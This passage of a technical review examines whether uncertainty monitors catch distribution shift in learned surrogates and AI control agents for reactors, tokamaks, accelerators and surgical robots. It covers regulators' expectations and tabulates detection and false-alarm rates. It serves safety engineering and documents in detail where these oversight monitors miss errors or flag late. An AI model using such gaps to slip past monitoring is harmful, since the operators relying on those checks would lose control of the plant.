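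4. If the reactor leaves its safe range, a conventional protection system takes over and alerts the human supervisor.

As conditions move away from those the physics model covers, the learned model loses authority and the system applies its most conservative limits. It then steers the core towards a safe shutdown, which is possible because this reactor has a safe state to go to.

The veto in this design is absolute, so a high rank can't make up for breaking a limit. Results from simulated teams of aircraft in another part of GURU show why this matters. The software there weighed keeping a safe distance against other goals. A new round of training raised the share of successful simulations from 56% to 70%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. If a monitor only subtracted an uncertainty penalty from each proposal's score, a large predicted benefit could outweigh the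 penalty in the same way.

Grosvenor and colleagues have built and tested only parts of the reactor design, and the demotion step and the physics veto remain proposals. One prototype fits a simple reactor model to hundreds of neutron simulations, then tries many sequences of drum movements and picks the one that best follows a power target within the temperature limits. They trained a second prototype, an anomaly detector, on normal operating data from a reactor of this general type, then added faults in the temperature sensors, the heat removal and the power level. Its anomaly score rose during each fault and fell back afterwards. They describe this as a sanity check rather than a result ready for deployment.

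Of the four scores computed from the same trained network in the anomaly test, distance to the nearest normal examples gave the best balance between catching faults and avoiding false alarms. The reactor design uses prediction error instead, so before building the proposed demotion step, the engineers would need to compare both signals on faults that make the agent's proposals unsafe.

### What regulators expect

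Regulators have so far written more about the general arrangement than about uncertainty thresholds. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, as set out in a 2024 assessment. The assessment also lists distribution shift, rare inputs and opacity among the ways AI can fail. In its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors, the commission anticipates autonomous operation.

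A study prepared for the commission by Idaho National Laboratory warns about software faults that are shared by every copy of a program and make them all fail together. It recommends diverse designs and independent backups. By that reasoning, a second copy of the same surrogate would add little protection.

In aviation, Grosvenor and colleagues cite guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and an industry standard still in development. They read these documents as putting a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, within hard limits and under human supervision. The FAA's first AI system for managing airspace, introduced in September 2026, leaves air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so the AI's role is advisory.

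These documents range from a gap assessment to a proposed rule and don't form a single set of certification requirements. But Grosvenor and colleagues find common demands in them, including a human who can always override the system and a documented record of its whole life cycle. Even a log entry, the mildest response to a flag, can contribute to that record. If the log also includes what the operator did and how the plant responded, it will gradually give engineers the real examples of unsound recommendations they need to calibrate the threshold.

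## Do these monitors catch real distribution shift?

In simulation, uncertainty monitors can detect unfamiliar conditions very well. But most tests score the monitor against the surrogate's errors, whereas an operator needs to know about the agent's errors. How much a test is worth depends partly on how its conditions differ from the training data. From least to most realistic, the conditions can be:

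- Held-out simulation, in which the simulator produces conditions that the researchers left out of training. The test shares any mistakes in the simulator.
- Another device, in which a surrogate trained on one machine makes predictions for a different one.
- Measured data, recorded from real equipment with its noise and faults.
- Live operation, in which the monitor runs while the plant does.

Whether these monitors work also depends on what counts as success. The weakest standard is that flags coincide with the surrogate's errors. A stricter one is that they coincide with the agent's unsound recommendations, and the strictest is that the monitor reduces harm to the plant.

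### A reactor surrogate in unfamiliar accidents

The most detailed reactor test comes from NAMAC, the advisory system for EBR-II. Lin and colleagues rated the coverage of its training database as a high-impact source of uncertainty. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023) tested whether epistemic uncertainty could reveal gaps in that coverage, using the surrogate that infers peak fuel temperature from pump speeds, coolant flows, sodium temperatures and similar readings. NAMAC bases its forecasts and advice on this inferred temperature, so an error in it can affect both.

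All the data came from GOTHIC, a simulator of coolant and heat flow, whose results Wang and colleagues treated as the truth. They trained the surrogate on 42 simulated accidents in which pump 1 slows down and pump 2 then speeds up to more than 130% of its normal speed. They evaluated it on three other sets:

- Set 1 has six more severe accidents, in which pump 2 reaches only 105% to 121%.
- Set 2 has four accidents similar to those in training.
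- Set 3 has three accidents in which pump 1 stops completely and pump 2 doesn't speed up at all.

To score the monitor, the researchers needed to know which situations the training data covered. They couldn't rely on the accident's settings, because a severe accident starts out much like a mild one, or on the range of each reading, because a combination of ordinary readings can be physically impossible. They therefore counted a situation as covered if the surrogate's prediction was accurate. As a result, the study measures how well uncertainty detects the surrogate's own errors, although the researchers describe the result as data coverage.

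They estimated uncertainty in two ways. The first was Monte Carlo dropout with 10,000 passes. The second was stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the training steps so that the network's weights keep moving among values that fit the data. Saved copies of the network form an ensemble, here with 1,000 members. The monitor flagged uncertainty above the 99th percentile of its values on the training data. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded the 99th percentile of the training errors.

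Wang and colleagues use "positive" to mean covered, so their false positives are misses and their false negatives are false alarms. The table restates their counts in terms of alarms.

| Evaluation set | Method | Accurate, no flag | Wrong, flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: more severe | Dropout | 1,426 | 2,442 | 40 | 94 |
| 1: more severe | SGLD | 768 | 3,159 | 42 | 33 |
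| 2: similar | Dropout | 2,584 | 0 | 79 | 5 |
| 2: similar | SGLD | 2,493 | 57 | 104 | 14 |
| 3: no response from pump 2 | Dropout | 88 | 3,809 | 6 | 98 |
| 3: no response from pump 2 | SGLD | 3 | 3,987 | 4 | 7 |
| All | Dropout | 4,098 | 6,251 | 125 | 197 |
| All | SGLD | 3,264 | 7,203 | 150 | 54 |

Overall, both methods flagged 98% of the wrong predictions, but dropout also flagged 4.6% of the accurate ones and SGLD flagged 1.6%. Dropout did much better here than in the experiments by Djupskås and colleagues, where its uncertainty hardly changed where the data had gaps.

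The set of more severe accidents gives the best evidence, because it contains many accurate and many wrong predictions. Early in each accident, the reactor behaved as it had in training, so the surrogate was accurate and its uncertainty was low. Errors and uncertainty both grew once pump 1 stopped slowing and pump 2's weaker response began to matter. Dropout flagged 98% of the errors and 6% of the accurate predictions, so it was detecting a change within the same accident, not just labeling whole accidents as unfamiliar.

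In the similar accidents, by contrast, dropout caught none of the 79 errors and SGLD caught 57 of 161. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the missed errors were all below 5 °C. But it shows that the monitors can miss most of a surrogate's errors in familiar conditions. The overall detection rate does not reveal this weakness because nearly all the errors came from the other two sets.

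In the accidents with no response from pump 2, dropout flagged 98 of the 186 accurate predictions. Wang and colleagues argue that these predictions were right by luck, because the predicted temperature followed the wrong curve and happened to match the true one for a while. If so, many of these false alarms were justified.

The three sets contain 10,671 predictions but only 13 accidents. Successive predictions within an accident are very similar, so the percentages are much less certain than they would be if the predictions were independent.

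### What tuning added

For a harder case, Wang and colleagues then switched to a recurrent network, trained it on 54 accidents that varied in four ways, and evaluated it on 14 others. In those 14, either pump 1 slowed further than in training, or pump 2 responded less strongly to the worst slowdown that training covered. They compared SGLD with two ensembles of ten networks each, one that predicted only the temperature and one that also predicted the noise.

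| Method | Thresholds | Accurate, no flag | Wrong, flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, temperature only | From training data | 3,156 | 6,995 | 479 | 948 |
| Ensemble, temperature only | Tuned | 5,744 | 5,603 | 163 | 68 |
| Ensemble, temperature and noise | From training data | 2,990 | 7,151 | 978 | 459 |
| Ensemble, temperature and noise | Tuned | 5,687 | 5,802 | 3 | 86 |
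| SGLD | From training data | 3,082 | 6,995 | 909 | 592 |
| SGLD | Tuned | 4,032 | 6,471 | 219 | 856 |

With thresholds from the training data, the ensemble that also predicted noise caught 88% of the errors and flagged 13% of the accurate predictions. After tuning, it caught all but three of 5,805 errors and flagged only 1.5% of the accurate predictions.

The tuning had two parts. First, Wang and colleagues changed the size of error that counted as wrong. They tried limits from 0.1 to 10 °C and chose 1.5 °C for this ensemble. Above that limit, its AUROC stayed close to 1.0. (For SGLD, the best AUROC was a little above 0.96.) Under the new limit, 2,324 predictions that had counted as wrong now counted as accurate, although the predictions themselves had not changed. The ensemble now caught every error but raised false alarms on 31% of the accurate predictions.

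Wang and colleagues next raised the uncertainty threshold to the value that minimized total error, weighting a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm. This value was far above any uncertainty in the training data, on which the ensemble members agree closely. They advise caution with such a high threshold, because the training uncertainty may be the best guide an engineer has.

Both thresholds appear to have been chosen using the same 14 accidents that produced the final scores. The near-perfect result therefore shows how well the signal can separate those accidents when the correct answers are already known. To find out how well the thresholds work elsewhere, an engineer would have to test them, unchanged, on new accidents.

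The surrogate in this study also monitors its own output. Wang and colleagues did not record whether NAMAC's recommended pump speed was sound when the inferred temperature was wrong, so the study gives no count of agent errors.

Wang and colleagues suggested distance-based methods as a next step, and LADDR, published the same year, applied one to EBR-II. Its evaluation also used the surrogate's error as the measure of success. Researchers have since tested uncertainty estimates on surrogates for other machines.

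### From one fusion device to another

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. A tall, narrow plasma can slip up or down into the wall, and controllers need an estimate of how fast that movement would grow. At a growth rate of 100 per second, the displacement multiplies by about 2.7 every 10 milliseconds. A detailed physics solver takes about three minutes to calculate the rate for one plasma state. The surrogate in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) predicts it in 35 milliseconds on one processor core.

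The surrogate was trained on plasma states from Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, and on synthetic scenarios for SPARC, a newer design with a taller plasma. The C-Mod states come from real experiments, but the solver calculated the growth rates for both devices. The reported errors therefore measure only how well the surrogate reproduces the solver's results.

Kumar and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks to put an interval around each prediction. The table gives the share of solver values that fell inside the intervals.

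| Test data | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC, all | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, extrapolation region | 81.4% | 88.7% |

The extrapolation region contains the tallest plasmas and those with unusually high pressure. The intervals were wider for these least familiar cases, but they still understated the risk. A 90% interval should miss one value in ten, and these missed almost one in five.

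It also ranked the errors fairly well. The mean error was 3.1 per second in the least uncertain quarter of the predictions and 18.3 in the most uncertain quarter. Some of that difference may arise because growth rates ranged from 5 to 1,200 per second, and faster growth may bring both larger errors and more disagreement.

In the closest thing to a test on another device, Kumar and colleagues trained the surrogate only on C-Mod and applied it to SPARC. They chose SPARC cases whose main plasma parameters overlapped with C-Mod's, although the walls and coils differ. The mean error was 18.7 per second, compared with 8.1 for a surrogate trained on both devices. The monitor flagged 67% of the cases, compared with 12% after joint training. They don't report errors separately for flagged and unflagged cases, so the unflagged third could be either dangerous misses or cases that the C-Mod data did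 cover.

They also used the surrogate as an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second. On the SPARC data, it missed 5.8% of the cases that should have triggered the alarm, and 11% of those misses had an uncertainty score below 1.8 times its usual value. Out of 1,000 fast-growing cases, the alarm would miss about 58, and about 6 of those would also have low uncertainty. Flagging every score above that threshold would catch the other 52, but an engineer can't tell how many false alarms this would cause without knowing how many accurate predictions also score above it.

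Kumar and colleagues call the score a warning signal rather than a certificate, and say that deployment would require measuring how many dangerous errors it catches at a given rate of flags. They suggest running the slow solver after a flag when time permits. The solver takes three minutes per case, so it could help someone plan an experiment but is too slow for a controller that acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds. Running the five networks in turn on one core also takes about 175 milliseconds, so a live monitor would need parallel hardware. The study did not include an agent, and Kumar and colleagues would leave the commands to conventional control software.

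### Good average coverage, poor coverage where it matters

FACET-II, an electron accelerator at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, produces pairs of short electron bunches. A surrogate predicts the beam from 37 machine settings in less than a second. In *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of a Normalizing Flow Surrogate*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) added conformal intervals to its predictions and tested them on 1,000 new simulations. The simulations used settings from the same range as in training, so they did not test the intervals under distribution shift.

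The intervals were meant to contain 90% of the simulated values, and on average they contained between 89.5% and 90.9%. But in the 20% of cases with the strongest compression of the leading bunch, fixed-width intervals contained only 62% of the values for the beam's horizontal dispersion. Intervals that widened where a second model predicted larger errors raised this to 80%.

The surrogate also smoothed out sharp spikes of current in compressed bunches. Its predicted peak was 30% to 41% of the simulated one, even though these bunches were well within the training range. More data might not fix this, and an ensemble would miss the error if every member smoothed the spikes the same way.

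Calibration data that resemble the training data too closely cause another problem. In the validation set left over from training, 62% of the simulations shared their injector settings with a training simulation. Intervals calibrated on that set covered 80% to 91% of new settings, depending on the beam property. An engineer who splits one set of simulator runs at random could easily make the same mistake.

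Wu and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to the physical accelerator or inside a control loop. An agent chooses settings to reach a goal, so it does not sample the range evenly. If it seeks high peak currents, it will spend most of its time among the compressed bunches, where coverage is worst. Wu and colleagues plan to test the intervals on the settings that a reinforcement-learning controller visits and to calibrate the intervals on experimental data.

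### Measured data from a test loop

Real equipment provides a harder test. In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) used measurements from an electrically heated laboratory loop in South Korea that reproduces the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. Every second, a surrogate uses the last 60 seconds of readings to forecast 77 quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, for the next ten seconds.

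They trained it on 8,410 seconds of normal operation, power reductions and a simulated loss of electrical power, then ran it on two new recordings. In one, they had inserted a heat pipe that carried heat away from the upper part of the reactor vessel. This was a dynamics shift, because the same heater power now had a different effect. The other recording had no hardware change but followed a power and flow schedule absent from training, so it was mainly a state shift.

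The surrogate's mean error was 2.91 on the original recordings and 7.06 on the new ones. This average mixes degrees, pressures and flows, so it has no single unit. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the shift, since the surrogate had trained on the original recordings. Still, the result shows that a surrogate that is accurate on its training data can be much less accurate on real equipment after an ordinary change.

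The monitor in this study compares forecasts with later measurements and issues a warning when the average error reaches 5. It does not use uncertainty. The frozen surrogate exceeded that limit in 57% of forecasts on average, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across six runs, so the warning was probably on almost all the time in some runs and seldom in others. Lim and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for normal operation and no detection rate, because they aimed to decide when to replace the surrogate.

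For that decision, they used a team of language-model agents to diagnose the errors and propose replacements. Fixed rules determined whether a new surrogate could replace the current one. This process reduced the mean error to 5.72 and the share of forecasts above the warning limit to 36%. The language models did not control the loop, so the study contains no control recommendations whose errors a monitor could have caught.

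An engineer could use these recordings to test familiarity directly, by computing an ensemble's uncertainty at each second and checking whether it rises before the forecast error does. The uncertainty might rise on the new schedule but stay low when the heat pipe first starts to work.

### A dropped needle in robotic suturing

In the medical example, the monitor is part of the agent it checks. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) used about 100 simulated demonstrations to train several copies of a program that guides a surgical robot's needle. The robot follows the average of the movements the copies propose. If the copies disagree much more than they did in familiar runs, the system is designed to hand control back to the surgeon.

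Empleo and colleagues tested the detector in a simulator by making the robot drop the needle and by moving the camera and the artificial tissue. The detector reacted to the dropped needle and to poor camera angles. It didn't always react when the tissue moved before the needle went in. This was often correct, because the new position looked like one from training and the robot could adjust. When the tissue moved after insertion, the uncertainty rose sharply.

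Such a flag can come late. In the dropped-needle case, the needle fell at step 8 and the detector raised its flag at step 30. The robot spent the 22 steps in between on a task it could no longer complete. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the robot's gripper or the tissue mostly hid the needle from the camera, so its absence changed the image very little.

In these tests, Empleo and colleagues displayed the flags but let the robot continue without a handover so that they could see what it did. They therefore did not test whether a surgeon could take over in time, or whether a handover would prevent an injury. Some of the flags may have been unnecessary, because in some flagged cases the robot tried to correct itself and complete the insertion.

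The published detection results may also be better than a single operation would achieve. Empleo and colleagues repeated the dropped-needle scenario 12 times and applied the detector to the highest uncertainty across the 12 runs, whereas a real robot has only one run. If a normal reading has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the highest of 12 independent normal readings has about a 46% chance, so the procedure could inflate both detections and false alarms unless the calibration allowed for it.

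The copies can also disagree when more than one action is familiar and safe. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, some copies may choose left and others right. Averaging their choices could steer the robot into the obstacle. A separate surrogate that predicts the effect of one proposed movement would not have this problem.

### What the tests have in common

The table places these studies beside LADDR and some of the robot tests.

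| Test | Conditions | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| EBR-II fuel temperature, including LADDR | Simulated accidents outside the training data | Detecting the surrogate's errors |
| C-Mod and SPARC | Synthetic cases for another device | Intervals and uncertainty that reflect the surrogate's errors |
| FACET-II beam | New simulations from the training range | Intervals that contain the simulated value |
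| Thermal-hydraulic loop | Measured data after a change in hardware or schedule | Lower surrogate error after adaptation |
| Robotic suturing | Simulated disturbances | A flag after the disturbance |
| Reinforcement-learning benchmarks | Simulated sensor and plant faults | A flag after the fault |
| Jenga robot | Real robot repeating commands that had toppled the tower | Harm avoided |

None of these studies measures how well a separate surrogate's uncertainty predicts an agent's individual errors, or tests such a monitor during live operation of a reactor, fusion device, accelerator, power grid or hospital. The Jenga robot provides the strongest evidence of harm avoided, but that hardware test included no safe commands.

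A monitor that catches most of the surrogate's errors can catch a much smaller share of the agent's. In a hypothetical plant, an agent makes 1,000 recommendations. The surrogate is inaccurate in 100 of these situations, and the monitor flags 98 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 situations where the surrogate is accurate. These rates, 98% and 5%, are close to those of the first EBR-II experiment.

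Now suppose the agent is wrong in 20 of the 100 situations where the surrogate is inaccurate, and in 27 of the other 900. If the flags depend only on the surrogate's accuracy, the monitor catches about 21 of the agent's 47 errors, or 45%, a figure that can't be calculated from the 98% alone. Only about 15% of the monitor's 143 flags coincide with an agent error. The monitor is still useful, since a flagged recommendation is about three times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

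Engineers could make the missing measurement in simulation, without a real plant. They could run NAMAC or another agent through several hundred new simulated accidents, record a separate surrogate's uncertainty before each action, and then simulate the result. They would count an action as unsound if it left the fuel too hot when a better action was available. They would have to fix the thresholds beforehand, and the accidents should include worn pumps and faulty sensors as well as more severe versions of the training cases. The simulator's errors would still affect the results, but measured numbers would replace the invented ones above.

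### How close are AI agents to reactor controls?

Most AI in American nuclear plants works with documents. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon, a California company, and several industry groups made an assistant called NIVA available to the country's commercial plants. It helps staff navigate large document collections, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all of the 94 reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations that year and that most had accepted. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes two companies that are adding AI to operator training simulators.

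These tools can influence a decision but don't move control rods. In the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), one expert thinks the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors.

Research reactors have gone further. PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University, is a test bed for AI tools, digital communication and cybersecurity, according to the university's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. On 13 July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* that a team had adjusted PUR-1's power remotely and automatically in real time, which it called a first.

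The team started with an ordinary automatic control loop and added a reinforcement-learning model to make it more autonomous. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor in Indiana through a network linking computers in Idaho with a cloud service in Virginia. It held the power steady by correcting small fluctuations, and nobody at the reactor moved the rod by hand. PUR-1's own safety system could override the control system throughout.

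An AI agent has helped control a real reactor, though a small one and for a modest task. The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention a familiarity monitor or a deliberate distribution shift, and it gives no error rates. The experiment shows that such control is possible, but it provides no evidence about whether a monitor could detect a bad recommendation.

A related project at PUR-1 already has many of the parts that a monitor would need. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a semi-autonomous design. One model identifies the reactor's operating state, and others reconstruct its power and radiation readings to detect anomalies. Fixed rules limit the possible actions, and another network forecasts the result of each one. The system then discards actions that would break a safety limit and chooses the highest-scoring one left.

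The forecasting network helps choose the action, so an independent check would need a separately trained surrogate running on the same readings. The team has tested the design on changes in power demand, noisier sensors, and false sensor data such as an attacker might inject. Chatzidakis notes that the amount of abnormal data available can limit how well the learned detectors perform. That limit will be hard to overcome at a live reactor because operators try to prevent the conditions that would test a monitor.

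Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA are planning a larger demonstration of an AI-driven autonomous reactor, called PROMETHEUS, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. They announced the collaboration in February 2026 and intend to check their models against real data from the laboratory's facilities. If they also log a separate surrogate's uncertainty before each of the agent's actions, they could collect the first direct evidence from a working reactor on whether the monitor catches real distribution shift, without giving it any control.
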